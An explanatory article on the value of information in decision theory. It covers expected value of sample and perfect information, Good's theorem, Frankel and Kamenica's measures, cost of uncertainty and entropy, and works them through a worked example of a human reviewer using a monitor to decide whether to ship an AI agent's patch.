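# The value of information in decisions: changed actions, expected loss and Blackwell's comparison of signals

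## Signals, beliefs and the payoff from knowing more

In statistics, economics and decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which a person's expected payoff rises when they can observe something before choosing. For example, a surgeon may order a scan before deciding whether to operate, or an oil company may pay for a seismic survey before deciding whether to drill. The information has value only through its effect on the decision. If the surgeon would operate whatever the scan showed, the scan has no value in this sense, however much the surgeon learns about the patient. The theory does not cover any value that knowledge may have for its own sake.

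Most of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, showed how a business could calculate the value of a statistical sample before paying for it. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, generalized the idea in "Information Value Theory", a 1966 article that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a consistent decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Most of the mathematics is simple, and one small example can show how it works.

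### A reviewer and a patch

An AI agent has written a patch, a small change to a piece of software, and a human reviewer must either ship it or hold it back. The right choice depends on whether the patch is faulty or sound, which the reviewer cannot see. Decision theorists call such an unknown fact the state. About one in five of this agent's patches have turned out faulty, so the reviewer takes the probability of a fault to be q = 0.2. This is the prior, the probability before any new observation.

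The reviewer also needs to know the payoff from each action in each state. Only the difference between the two actions' payoffs affects the choice, so shipping can count as zero in both states and holding as a gain or loss relative to it.

| | Patch faulty | Patch sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Holding a faulty patch gains the value of avoiding a breakdown, minus the loss from the delay, while holding a sound patch only loses time. The units are arbitrary and could be thousands of dollars. The two stakes add up to 1 only to simplify the arithmetic. A decision problem is a set of available actions together with the payoff of each action in each state.

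Suppose the reviewer's probability of a fault is p. The expected payoff from holding, which weights each payoff by its probability, is

$$0.7p - 0.3(1-p) = p - 0.3.$$

Holding the patch beats shipping it when p is above the threshold r, which is 0.3 here. In general, r is the loss from holding a sound patch divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from holding a faulty one. At the prior of 0.2, holding has an expected payoff of −0.1, so the reviewer ships by default.

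The best payoff the reviewer can expect at belief p is therefore the larger of 0 and p − 0.3. Its graph is flat at zero up to p = 0.3 and then rises in a straight line. Economists call this the indirect utility function.

### Monitor A

Now give the reviewer a monitor, an automatic check that either raises an alarm about a patch or stays quiet. Monitor A raises an alarm on 80% of faulty patches and on 10% of sound ones. Those two numbers describe it completely for the purpose at hand. A signal, in this theory, is nothing more than a list of the probabilities of each possible observation in each state. (Statisticians say "experiment" for the same thing, even when nobody experiments on anything.) In a thousand patches the reviewer should expect roughly this:

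| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Quiet | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the observation. The rule divides the probability of a fault together with an alarm by the probability of an alarm of any kind:

$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8 + 0.8\times 0.1} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 0.667.$$

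After a quiet result the same calculation gives 0.04/0.76, or about 0.053. A third of the alarms are false, even though the monitor errs on only a tenth of sound patches, because sound patches outnumber faulty ones by four to one.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior: 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.053 = 0.2. This holds for every signal and is usually called the martingale property of beliefs (Tamuz 2026, *The Value and Cost of Information*). A reviewer who expects to be more worried, on average, after consulting the monitor should therefore be more worried already.

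### The value of a signal

The reviewer can value the monitor before using it by working backwards, in two steps set out by Raiffa and Schlaifer. The reviewer first finds the best action for each possible observation, then averages the resulting payoffs using the current probabilities of the observations. They called the second step preposterior analysis.

After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.667, well above the threshold, so the reviewer holds the patch for an expected payoff of 0.667 − 0.3 = 0.367. After a quiet result, the probability is 0.053, so the reviewer ships the patch for a payoff of 0. Alarms occur 24% of the time, so the expected payoff with the monitor is 0.24 × 0.367 = 0.088. Without the monitor, the reviewer ships everything and gets 0. The value of monitor A is the difference, 0.088 per patch.

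The table of a thousand patches gives the same answer and is easier to check. The reviewer now holds 240 patches, of which 160 are faulty and 80 are sound. Holding a faulty patch gains 0.7, for a total of 112, and holding a sound one loses 0.3, for a total of 24. The net gain is 88 over the thousand patches.

In general, write u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s, and x for an observation. The value of a signal is

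$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,u(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

The first term is an expected maximum, because the decision-maker chooses the best action after each observation and then averages the payoffs. The second is a maximum expectation, because the decision-maker averages first and then chooses one action for every case. The value of information comes entirely from this change of order. Textbooks following Raiffa and Schlaifer call the first term minus the second the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. Tamuz uses "value" for the first term alone, which doesn't affect comparisons of signals in a given decision problem because the second term is the same for all of them.

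The value is an average, and the monitor will sometimes leave the reviewer worse off. On those 80 sound patches in a thousand, the reviewer would have been right to ship, but the alarm leads to a delay with a loss of 0.3.

The value of a signal is also measured before costs. Raiffa and Schlaifer assume that the cost of an observation is subtracted from the payoff of the final action, and they call the remainder the expected net gain of sampling. If monitor A costs 0.05 per patch to run, the reviewer's net gain is 0.038. At 0.1 per patch, the monitor is not worth running, even though it is fairly accurate. When the cost cannot be separated from the payoff in this way, as with a delay that matters only if the patch is faulty, the reviewer has to work with the payoff of the whole plan, and the signal no longer has a separate value.

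### The limit set by perfect information

A check that revealed the state exactly would let the reviewer hold the 20% of patches that are faulty, gaining 0.7 on each, and ship the rest. The expected payoff would be 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Since the payoff without information is 0, perfect information is worth 0.14 per patch. Raiffa and Schlaifer named this the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI.

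No signal about the state can be worth more than perfect information, which lets the reviewer choose the best action in every state. No plan can earn a higher payoff in any state than the best action for that state. Monitor A's signal is worth 0.088, about 63% of the 0.14 that perfect information is worth.

This limit is useful because it is easy to compute from the prior and the payoffs alone. The reviewer can find it before knowing anything about the tools' error rates and rule out any check that costs more than 0.14 per patch. Raiffa and Schlaifer used the same reasoning to cap the size of a sample, and they noticed that the cap falls as evidence comes in. With monitor A already running, a second check can gain the reviewer at most 0.052, so it is not worth adding at a higher cost, however good it is.

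Howard called perfect information "clairvoyance" and asked what a company should pay a clairvoyant. He compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that nobody can build but whose efficiency no real engine can beat. In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. If the company bids below its rivals, it earns its bid minus its cost; otherwise it earns nothing. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 9/32, or about 0.28.

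Learning its own cost exactly would be worth only 1/96 to this company, even though the cost could be anything from zero to more than three times the expected profit. The company would use the knowledge only to shift its bid to 1 plus half the cost, which is between 1 and 1.5 and so close to the 1.25 it would have bid anyway. Howard advises against hiring cost accountants unless they charge considerably less than 1/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid in advance would be worth 27/96, because the company could bid just under it when that was profitable and stay out when it was not, which would double the expected profit.

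So one unknown is worth twenty-seven times as much to resolve as another, though its range is only twice as wide. Howard wanted to make this point to people who tried to apply Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, but a decision-maker also needs to consider consequences. If losing all one's money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same information in Shannon's sense.

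### Why a free signal cannot lower the expected payoff

Monitor A has a positive value, but could some other signal have a negative one, even if it were free? Good took up this question because of a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957, which Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that and much else about the race. On the view Ayer was attacking, a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, so both figures are correct. Why, then, should anyone prefer to base the bet on the second?

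Good's answer was that the second has the higher expected payoff, or at least never a lower one. The argument takes a few lines. Let a₀ be the action that is best at the prior. After any observation x, the best action at the posterior is at least as good as a₀, judged at that posterior, because a₀ is still available:

$$\max_a E[u(a)\mid x] \;\ge\; E[u(a_0)\mid x].$$

Multiplying both sides by the probability of x and summing over all observations turns the left side into the expected payoff with the signal. The right side becomes the expected payoff of a₀ at the prior, because the posteriors average back to the prior. This is the best the decision-maker can do without the signal, so the value of a free signal is never negative. It is zero exactly when a₀ remains among the best actions after every observation that could occur. For example, a monitor that alarmed on 40% of faulty patches and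 30% of sound ones would have zero value, because an alarm would raise the probability of a fault only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the reviewer would ship either way.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow offer a comparison that needs no algebra. Observations correspond to the states of a country, and actions to tax regimes. A government that can set a different regime in each state will raise total income at least as much as one that must impose a single regime everywhere, since it could choose the same regime for every state.

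The value of monitor A can also be shown on the graph of the reviewer's best payoff, which is flat up to 0.3 and rises after it. A straight line joins the points on the graph for the two posteriors, 0.053 and 0.667. The value of monitor A is the line's height above the graph at the prior, 0.2, which is 0.088. The line can never pass below the graph, because the graph is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each action, so it can only bend upwards. The philosopher Frank Ramsey drew essentially this figure in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages later published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

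Nobody in this history had a clear claim to have made the argument first. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who had read other unpublished work by Ramsey. L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954, and Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer's treatment. Raiffa and Schlaifer themselves thought it "better than even money" that any given formula in their book had already appeared somewhere.

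The proof is valid, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject something that went into it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes several of these assumptions explicit, and others have added to the list:

- The decision-maker maximises expected payoff, and the choice of action does not itself alter the probabilities of the states or serve as evidence about them.
- The signal is free in every respect. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs along with money.
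- Making the observation leaves the state, the available actions and their payoffs as they were. Skyrms recalls the film comedy in which Costello, asked whether the one vital match is dry, replies that he lit it a while ago to make sure. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, has a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is.
- The decision-maker will update by Bayes' rule, will then take the best action, and is certain of both beforehand. A reviewer with the wrong alarm rates in mind would still expect to gain from the monitor and could lose by it on average.
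- Exactly one of the listed observations occurs, and the decision-maker can tell which. An alarm is easy to recognise; a glance at a clock face with no markings may not be so clear-cut.
- There is one decision-maker, and nobody else behaves differently because that person is better informed.

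## The value of one observation: what is gained by changing the action

Monitor A is worth 0.088 per patch on average, a figure the reviewer can work out before the monitor runs. After it has run on a particular patch, the reviewer may want to know what that one alarm or quiet result was worth. An editor deciding whether a finding deserves publication, for example, asks the same question about news that has already arrived, as does a buyer who pays an informant according to what the informant turns up. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a definition that fits all of these cases.

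### Two actions compared at one belief

Someone starts with the belief q, sees an observation and moves to the belief p. Write a*(q) for the action that is best at q and a*(p) for the action that is best at p. The value of the observation is

$$v(p,q) = E_p[u(a^*(p),s)] - E_p[u(a^*(q),s)].$$

Both terms are expected payoffs under the new belief, p. The first is for the action that now looks best, a*(p), and the second is for the action the person would have taken without looking. If the two actions are the same, the value is zero. It can't be negative, because no action has a higher expected payoff than a*(p) at p.

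When payoffs are in money, v(p,q) is the most the person could have paid for the observation without regretting the purchase after seeing it. Frankel and Kamenica also interpret v(p,q) as the loss from continuing to act on q when the evidence supports p.

The quantity is much older than their paper. Raiffa and Schlaifer called it the conditional value of sample information in 1961. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* (1984) used it to measure how much information a piece of data contains. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) applied it to human checks on AI predictions, under the name "boundary regret". There the default is the best action given the AI's prediction, and the regret is what one would lose by sticking to that action after hearing from the human.

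The definition takes the observation in isolation. If a second check is coming anyway, the first may be worth less than v, or more.

### The threshold case

The reviewer's choice between shipping and holding is the simplest case, and Frankel and Kamenica work it out in full. Shipping counts as zero and holding is worth p − r, where r is the threshold. If p and q are on the same side of r, the same action is best at both and v is zero. If q is below r and p above it, the reviewer switches from shipping to holding and gains p − r. If q is above r and p below it, the reviewer switches from holding to shipping and avoids a loss of r − p. So

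$$v(p,q) = \begin{cases} |p-r| & \text{if } r \text{ lies strictly between } p \text{ and } q,\\ 0 & \text{if } p \text{ and } q \text{ lie on the same side of } r.\end{cases}$$

The prior affects the value of an observation only through which side of the threshold it is on. With r = 0.5, moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, but moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing because the patch would have been held anyway. Moving from 0.01 to 0.9 is also worth 0.4. Someone who starts at 0.01, nearly sure the patch is sound, learns far more in the everyday sense than someone who starts at 0.49, but the observation is worth the same to both because both switch from shipping the patch to holding it.

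The value v can depend on the direction in which a belief moves, so it is not a distance between beliefs, as DeGroot pointed out for measures of this kind in general. For the reviewer, with r = 0.3, moving from 0.2 to 0.667 is worth 0.367, but moving back would be worth only 0.1.

Each of monitor A's alarms is worth 0.367, while a quiet result is worth nothing because it moves the reviewer away from the threshold for changing the action. Alarms make up 24% of results, so the average value of a result is 0.24 × 0.367 = 0.088, which equals the value of the signal.

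### Why the average always matches

The same match holds for every signal and every decision problem. Let a₀ be the action that is best at the prior q, and let pₓ be the posterior after observation x. The average value of an observation is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,v(p_x,q) = \sum_x P(x)\max_a E_{p_x}[u(a,s)] \;-\; \sum_x P(x)\,E_{p_x}[u(a_0,s)].$$

The posteriors average to the prior, so the last sum is the expected payoff of a₀ at the prior, which is the highest available without the signal. The right-hand side is therefore the value of the signal. Shah and colleagues have verified this result in Lean, a computer proof checker, for any problem with finitely many actions.

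*The Last Expectation* (2026) gives two equivalent ways to calculate the value of an observation for decisions that minimise an expected cost. One averages the cost reduction over all possible measurement outcomes, and the other subtracts the average cost with the measurement from the cost without it.

The averaging form can also be used with records alone, without a model of the signal. Frankel and Kamenica imagine an econometrician who doesn't know how a source works but has a list of the posteriors that people with the same prior reached after consulting it. Averaging v over the list gives an unbiased estimate of the source's value, and the estimate can't be negative. The reviewer could do this with a log of past patches, provided the posteriors in it were sensible.

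### How often the action changes

A signal can be rated by how often it changes the decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) defines this measure as the probability that the best action with the information differs from the best action without it, and offers it as an alternative to the information value. For monitor A, this probability is 24%.

The two measures can rank signals in opposite orders. Consider a monitor that alarms on 80% of faulty patches, as monitor A does, but also on 42.5% of sound ones. It alarms on half of all patches, and an alarm raises the probability of a fault to 0.32, just enough to make the reviewer hold the patch. This monitor changes the action twice as often as monitor A, but each alarm is worth only 0.02, so the monitor is worth 0.01 per patch, about a ninth as much as monitor A. A monitor that alarms on half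 of the faulty patches and never on a sound one changes the action on only 10% of patches, but each alarm is worth 0.7, so the monitor is worth 0.07 per patch.

The probability of a change is still useful as a screen, because a signal that can never change the action is worth nothing. It also shows a risk that the average does not. *Beyond expected values* (2023), which deals with environmental management, proposes calculating the standard deviation of v and the probability that v will be low, the second mainly for risk-averse decision-makers. Monitor A is risky by those measures, since 76% of its results are worth nothing and the standard deviation of v is 0.157, nearly twice the mean.

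### Bad news can be worth having

An alarm may seem to have negative value because it leaves the reviewer expecting a worse outcome. The reviewer's payoff table doesn't show this worsening because it sets the payoff from shipping to zero in both states. Suppose the actual loss is 1 from a breakdown and 0.3 from a delay, which keeps the payoff differences between the two actions the same. At the prior, the reviewer ships and expects a payoff of −0.2.

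| | Expected payoff before | Expected payoff after | Change | Value of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.367 |
| Quiet | −0.2 | −0.053 | +0.147 | 0 |

The alarm lowers the reviewer's expected payoff by 0.1, but it is the only result with any value, because it stops the reviewer from shipping the patch. Shipping after the alarm would have an expected payoff of −0.667. The quiet result is good news but has no value, because the reviewer does what they would have done without it.

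DeGroot considers defining the information in an observation as the change in expected payoff, but rejects this definition, which would give the alarm negative information. DeGroot argues that someone should neither regret nor ignore an observation that lowers their expected payoff, because it is a sign that their earlier belief may have been misleading. *Beyond expected values* also distinguishes between how much a new data point changes what a manager expects from the system and how much the manager gains, if anything, by choosing a better action than the original plan.

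Another reason to prefer v is that adding a constant to both actions' payoffs in one state doesn't affect it, because v depends only on the difference between two actions' expected payoffs at the same belief. Adding such a constant can, however, make an observation that lowered the expected payoff raise it instead. For example, if the payoff from shipping is set to zero, an alarm raises the expected payoff from 0 to 0.367.

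### Hindsight

Every alarm from monitor A has a value v of 0.367, including the third that are false, because the reviewer can't tell a true alarm from a false one when it sounds. Holding the patch gains 0.7 if the alarm is true and loses 0.3 if it is false, so v is the average over both cases, two-thirds of 0.7 minus one-third of 0.3.

The same goes for quiet results. In a thousand patches, 40 faulty ones get past the monitor and cause breakdowns, but this doesn't give the quiet results a negative value, because the reviewer would have shipped the same 40 patches without a monitor.

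DeGroot uses "retrospective information" for the gain from an earlier change of action, measured at a belief that the person reaches later. Suppose the reviewer holds a patch after an alarm, and a full test is then run. If the test shows that the patch was sound, the alarm's retrospective value is −0.3. If it finds a fault, the value is 0.7. DeGroot proves that the value a person expects to assign later to a past observation always equals the value they assign it now, so before the test the reviewer expects a retrospective value of 0.367.

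The reviewer can check a monitor fairly against outcomes by averaging the hindsight gains over a long run of alarms. The average should be about 0.367 if the reviewer's probabilities are right. The reviewer learns very little from a single false alarm, and it doesn't show that holding the patch was a mistake.

### The default action

The value of an observation depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose the reviewer also handles patches from a less reliable agent, 40% of which are faulty, and holds them by default. An alarm from monitor A raises the probability of a fault to 0.842, but it is worth nothing because the reviewer would have held the patch anyway. A quiet result lowers the probability to 0.129, below the threshold for holding, and is worth 0.171. Quiet results occur 62% of the time, so the monitor is worth 0.106 per patch. All of this value comes from quiet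 results, which were worth nothing with the first agent.

The default in the definition is the best action at the prior, and it is easy to substitute another action by accident. Suppose the company requires reviewers to hold every patch unless a monitor clears it, and applies this rule to the first agent, whose patches are faulty only a fifth of the time. Measured against that rule, each quiet result from monitor A gains 0.247, and the monitor appears to be worth 0.188 per patch. But the company could have gained 0.1 of this without the monitor, by dropping the rule and shipping every patch.

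Changing the payoffs can matter as much as changing the prior, because it moves the threshold. Shah and colleagues tried this with an AI classifier and five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. The classifier's probability set the default action, and the radiologist's reading was the observation. They varied the payoffs and kept the classifier and the readings fixed.

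With a threshold of 1/2, each of the 25 pairs had some readings with value. When a correct negative was worth five times as much as a correct positive, the threshold rose to 5/6, where few of the classifier's probabilities lay, and in 18 of the 25 pairs no reading had any value. Among the tenth of cases where reader and classifier disagreed most, 11% of readings had zero value at a threshold of 1/2, compared with 97% at 5/6.

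These values are estimates. They depend on a fitted model of how far a reading should shift the classifier's probability, and they treat the majority view of the other four radiologists as the true diagnosis. The method is also sensitive to errors in the probabilities. In one simulated test, after the starting belief was shifted by 1 in log-odds (as from 50% to 73%), the method gave a positive value in about half of the cases where the true value was zero. Still, the main result matches what the threshold formula predicts, and it would take large errors to produce a gap between 11% and 97%.

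### Ties

If the prior is exactly at the threshold, both actions are equally good and the default is arbitrary. With monitor A and a prior of 0.3, an alarm raises the posterior to 0.774 and a quiet result lowers it to 0.087. The alarm is worth 0.474 if the reviewer would otherwise have shipped, and the quiet result is worth 0.213 if the reviewer would otherwise have held. A result that doesn't change the action is worth nothing. Frankel and Kamenica assume that the person chooses by tossing a coin, so each result gets half of its possible value, |p − r|/2.

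The choice of convention doesn't change the signal's value. The averaging proof works for any a₀ that is best at the prior, and all three conventions give monitor A a value of 0.147 per patch. This is higher than its value at a prior of 0.2 or 0.4, because an undecided reviewer can use either result.

### Actions that vary continuously

In many decisions the action is a quantity, such as a price or a dose, and a small change in belief leads to a small change in the action. The usual model is quadratic loss: the state s is a number, the person picks a number a, and the payoff is −(a − s)². At belief p, the expected loss from choosing a is the variance of s plus the squared gap between a and the mean of s:

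$$E_p[(a-s)^2] = \mathrm{Var}_p(s) + (a - E_p[s])^2.$$

The best action is therefore the mean. To find v, compare the new mean with the old one at the new belief. The variance is the same for both and cancels, leaving

$$v(p,q) = (E_p[s]-E_q[s])^2.$$

Suppose the reviewer can release a patch to any share of users. The ideal share is 1 if the patch is sound and 0 if it is faulty, and the loss is the square of the distance from the ideal. The best share is then the probability that the patch is sound. The reviewer starts at 80%, cuts the release to 33% after an alarm and expands it to 95% after a quiet result. The value of each observation is the square of the change in share, which is 0.467², or 0.218, for the alarm and 0.147², or 0.022, for the quiet result. Here even a quiet result has some value, though only a tenth of the alarm's.

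Almost every observation has some value under quadratic loss. The exceptions are those that leave the mean unchanged. For instance, a cost estimator who learns that a job is riskier than expected, but no more expensive on average, gives the same estimate as before.

The probability of changing the action is even less informative here, as an example of DeGroot's shows. An instrument gives a reading spread evenly between 0 and 3 in one state and between 1 and 4 in the other. Two-thirds of the time the reading lies between 1 and 3, where it is equally likely in both states and worth nothing. Otherwise it reveals the state. A coarser version of the instrument shows only whether the reading is above 2. Each of its results shifts the belief a little and so has some value. But with even prior odds and states numbered 0 and 1, each of those results is worth only 1/36. The full reading is worth 1/4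 when it reveals the state, which happens a third of the time, so its average value is 1/12, three times as much.

### When a signal has any value at all

In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2020) define the confidence set of a prior as the set of beliefs at which every action that was best at the prior is still best. They show that a signal has positive value if and only if the posterior has a positive probability of falling outside this set.

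If a single action is best under the prior, the signal is worthless exactly when that action stays best after every observation that can occur, which is the condition from Good's proof. If several actions tie under the prior, the same reasoning applies to each, so the definition requires all of them to stay best.

In the reviewer's problem, with a prior of 0.2, the confidence set runs from 0 to 0.3. With a prior of 0.3, it shrinks to the single point 0.3, because shipping is best only at or below that point and holding is best only at or above it. At that prior, any signal that moves the belief has positive value. In the staged release, the set is also a single point, whatever the prior.

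In De Lara and Gossner's example, the three useful actions yield 3(1 − p), 2 and 5p/2 when the second state has probability p. The safe action, which always yields 2, is best between p = 1/3 and p = 4/5, so that interval is the confidence set for a prior of 1/2. A signal that moves the belief to 0.35 or 0.65 with equal probability is worth nothing, because the safe action is still best at both beliefs. A signal that moves it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability is worth 0.05, because half the time the belief is 0.3 and the first action yields 2.1 instead of 2.

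With three states, such as a patch that is sound, crashes or leaks data, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and straight lines divide it into one region for each action. An observation has value only if it can move the belief into a different region, so a small change in belief can be worth more than a large one. Shah and colleagues built a simulation in which a safe action remained best at every belief the human's input could produce, so the input's value for the decision was zero in every case. The input still improved predictions by 0.595 on log loss, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, compared with 0.408 in a simulation where it often changed the action.

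De Lara and Gossner also show that the value of a signal is at most a constant times the average distance from the posterior to the confidence set. For the reviewer, the value equals this bound. Monitor A raises an alarm 24% of the time, and an alarm moves the posterior to a point 0.367 outside the set.

The condition can easily rule out a weak monitor. To raise the reviewer's probability of a fault from 0.2 to above 0.3, an alarm has to be more than 12/7 (about 1.7) times as likely on a faulty patch as on a sound one. A monitor with a lower ratio is worth nothing to this reviewer, even if it is free and the reviewer runs it on every patch.

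## The fall in expected loss, and why it agrees with the first measure only on average

By the measure v(p,q), monitor A's quiet results are worth nothing, because the reviewer would have shipped those patches anyway. Yet a quiet result cuts the probability of a fault from 20% to about 5%, which makes shipping much less risky. Another measure counts this reduction in risk. It values an observation by how much it reduces the loss a person expects to suffer because they don't know the state.

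### The cost of uncertainty

Frankel and Kamenica call the expected loss from not knowing the state the cost of uncertainty. At belief q it is

$$C(q) = E_q\big[\max_a u(a,s)\big] - \max_a E_q[u(a,s)].$$

This is the expected value of perfect information at belief q, which is the expected payoff from learning the state before acting minus the expected payoff from acting now.

A reviewer who knew the state would hold only the faulty patches, for an expected payoff of 0.7q. A reviewer who doesn't know it gets the larger of 0 and q − 0.3. Subtracting gives

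$$C(q) = \begin{cases} 0.7\,q & \text{if } q \le 0.3,\\ 0.3\,(1-q) & \text{if } q > 0.3.\end{cases}$$

The reviewer ships the patch when q is below 0.3, and loses 0.7 if it is faulty. At higher values of q the reviewer holds the patch, and loses 0.3 if it is sound. The expected loss therefore rises in a straight line from zero at q = 0 to 0.21 at q = 0.3, then falls in a straight line to zero at q = 1.

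In any decision problem, C is zero when the person is certain of the state, since they have nothing left to learn. It is also concave, meaning a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes above the graph. The first term in its definition is an average of fixed payoffs, so its graph is straight. The second is the best expected payoff, whose graph can only bend upwards. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives a graph that can only bend downwards.

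Concavity matters because the posteriors average to the prior. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a concave graph at several points is never more than its height at the average of those points. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses this to show that no signal can raise the expected cost of uncertainty.

### Measuring one result by the fall in C

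The information in an observation that moves the belief from q to p is now C(q) − C(p). For monitor A:

| | Share of results | C before | C after | Fall in C | v(p,q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.367 |
| Quiet | 76% | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0 |

The average fall in expected loss is 0.24 × 0.04 + 0.76 × 0.103 = 0.088, which equals both the average of v and the value of the signal. But quiet results account for 89% of this total, whereas they accounted for none of it under the first measure.

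The two measures have the same average for any signal. The expected payoff from learning the state is linear in the belief, so its average over the posteriors equals its value at the prior, and it cancels out of the average fall in expected loss. That fall therefore equals the average rise in the best expected payoff, which is the definition of the signal's value.

For a single observation, the fall can be negative. For example, a noisier monitor might alarm on 80% of faulty patches and 30% of sound ones. An alarm raises the probability of a fault to 0.4, so the reviewer holds the patch and gains 0.1 by the measure v. But C rises from 0.14 to 0.18, because the reviewer is much less sure of doing the right thing. A quiet result lowers C by 0.093. Averaged over both results, C falls by 0.04, which is again the value of the signal.

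Adding a constant to every action's payoff in one state doesn't change v, and it doesn't change the fall in C either, because both terms of C move by the same amount. For example, when a breakdown loses 1 and a delay loses 0.3, an alarm lowers the reviewer's expected payoff by 0.1. It lowers the expected payoff with perfect knowledge by 0.14, because someone who knew the state would still have to delay a faulty patch. The gap between the two narrows by 0.04, as in the table.

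### Entropy, and information below zero

A person may want to measure uncertainty without specifying a decision. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, allowed for this. He started with any function that assigns a non-negative number to each belief, and defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in that number. The choice of function normally depends on what the knowledge is for. If the actions and losses are known, the function would presumably come from them.

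The most familiar choice is Shannon's entropy. For a belief that gives probability q_s to each state s,

$$H(q) = -\sum_s q_s \log_2 q_s.$$

Entropy is 0 bits for someone who is certain and 1 bit for someone who thinks two states equally likely. At the reviewer's prior of 0.2 it is 0.72 bits. A quiet result from monitor A lowers it to 0.30, but an alarm raises it to 0.92, because the alarm moves the probability to 0.667, which is closer to an even chance than 0.2 is. The alarm is the only observation that changes what the reviewer does, yet by this measure it carries −0.20 bits of information. The average over alarms and quiet results is still positive, at 0.275 bits.

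Negative information surprises even people who work with these measures. In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis (2021) describes replying to a question on Twitter that information gain could never be negative, then remembering a table in one of Gureckis's own papers that showed a negative case. The confusion arises partly because the same name covers two quantities. In information theory, "information gain" usually means the average over all possible observations, which is never negative. Statisticians and cognitive scientists also use it for the gain from a single observation, which can be negative because the observation can leave a person less sure than before. The statistician Dennis Lindley explained in 1956 that a surprising value may have this effect.

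Even the average gain is guaranteed not to be negative only when the person calculates it with their own probabilities. Gureckis describes simulations by Fred Callaway in which the prior is so far off that nearly every observation is a surprise, and the average gain over real data is negative. Similarly, if 90% of the agent's patches were faulty but the reviewer started each time from a 20% probability of a fault, monitor A would alarm on 73% of patches and the reviewer's entropy would rise by 0.029 bits on average. Acting on the monitor would still gain 0.501 per patch compared with shipping everything.

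### Three axioms for a measure of information

Entropy gives a figure in bits that has no obvious relation to the reviewer's 0.088, and one could invent any number of other formulas. Frankel and Kamenica therefore ask which formulas have a decision behind them. They call a measure of information d(p,q) valid if there is some decision problem in which it equals the value of moving from q to p. Their first theorem is that a measure is valid if and only if it satisfies three axioms:

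- Null-information: an observation that leaves the belief unchanged carries no information, so d(q,q) = 0.
- Positivity: no observation carries a negative amount.
- Order-invariance: when a person observes two signals one after the other, the expected total amount of information doesn't depend on which comes first.

Order-invariance is the least obvious of these properties. Suppose the reviewer can use both monitor A and a full test that reveals the state. The average total of v is 0.14 in either order. If the monitor comes first, v averages 0.088 for the monitor and 0.052 for the test. If the test comes first, v averages 0.14 for the test and 0 for the monitor, because the test has already revealed the state.

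This holds only on average. Suppose a sound patch sets off a false alarm. If the alarm comes first, it is worth 0.367, and the test that then clears the patch is worth another 0.3. If the test comes first, neither result has any value, because the reviewer's decision to ship the patch never changes. Frankel and Kamenica point out that requiring equal totals in every case would be too strong, because together with the other two axioms it would leave only the measure that is zero for every observation.

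Unlike v, the fall in C adds up in every case, because the total depends only on where the belief starts and ends. It also satisfies null-information, but it fails positivity, as we saw with the noisier monitor. No useful measure can both avoid negative values and add up exactly along every path.

To prove that the axioms are sufficient, Frankel and Kamenica construct a decision problem in which a person reports a probability for each state. The person's loss is the amount of information, measured by d, that learning the true state would give someone who believed the report. If d satisfies the axioms, the best report is the person's actual belief, and the value of an observation in this problem equals d.

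DeGroot showed in 1984 that the expected amounts add up in this way for every measure that comes from a decision problem. Only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined below, had once seemed to have this property, a claim DeGroot traced to Lindley's 1956 paper, among others.

### Which measures of uncertainty have a decision behind them

The second theorem does the same for uncertainty. A measure H(q) is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem if and only if it is zero at certainty and concave. Frankel and Kamenica claim little credit for this result, which restates a well-known fact about expected payoffs. The conditions are easy to apply, and both entropy and the variance of a number-valued state satisfy them.

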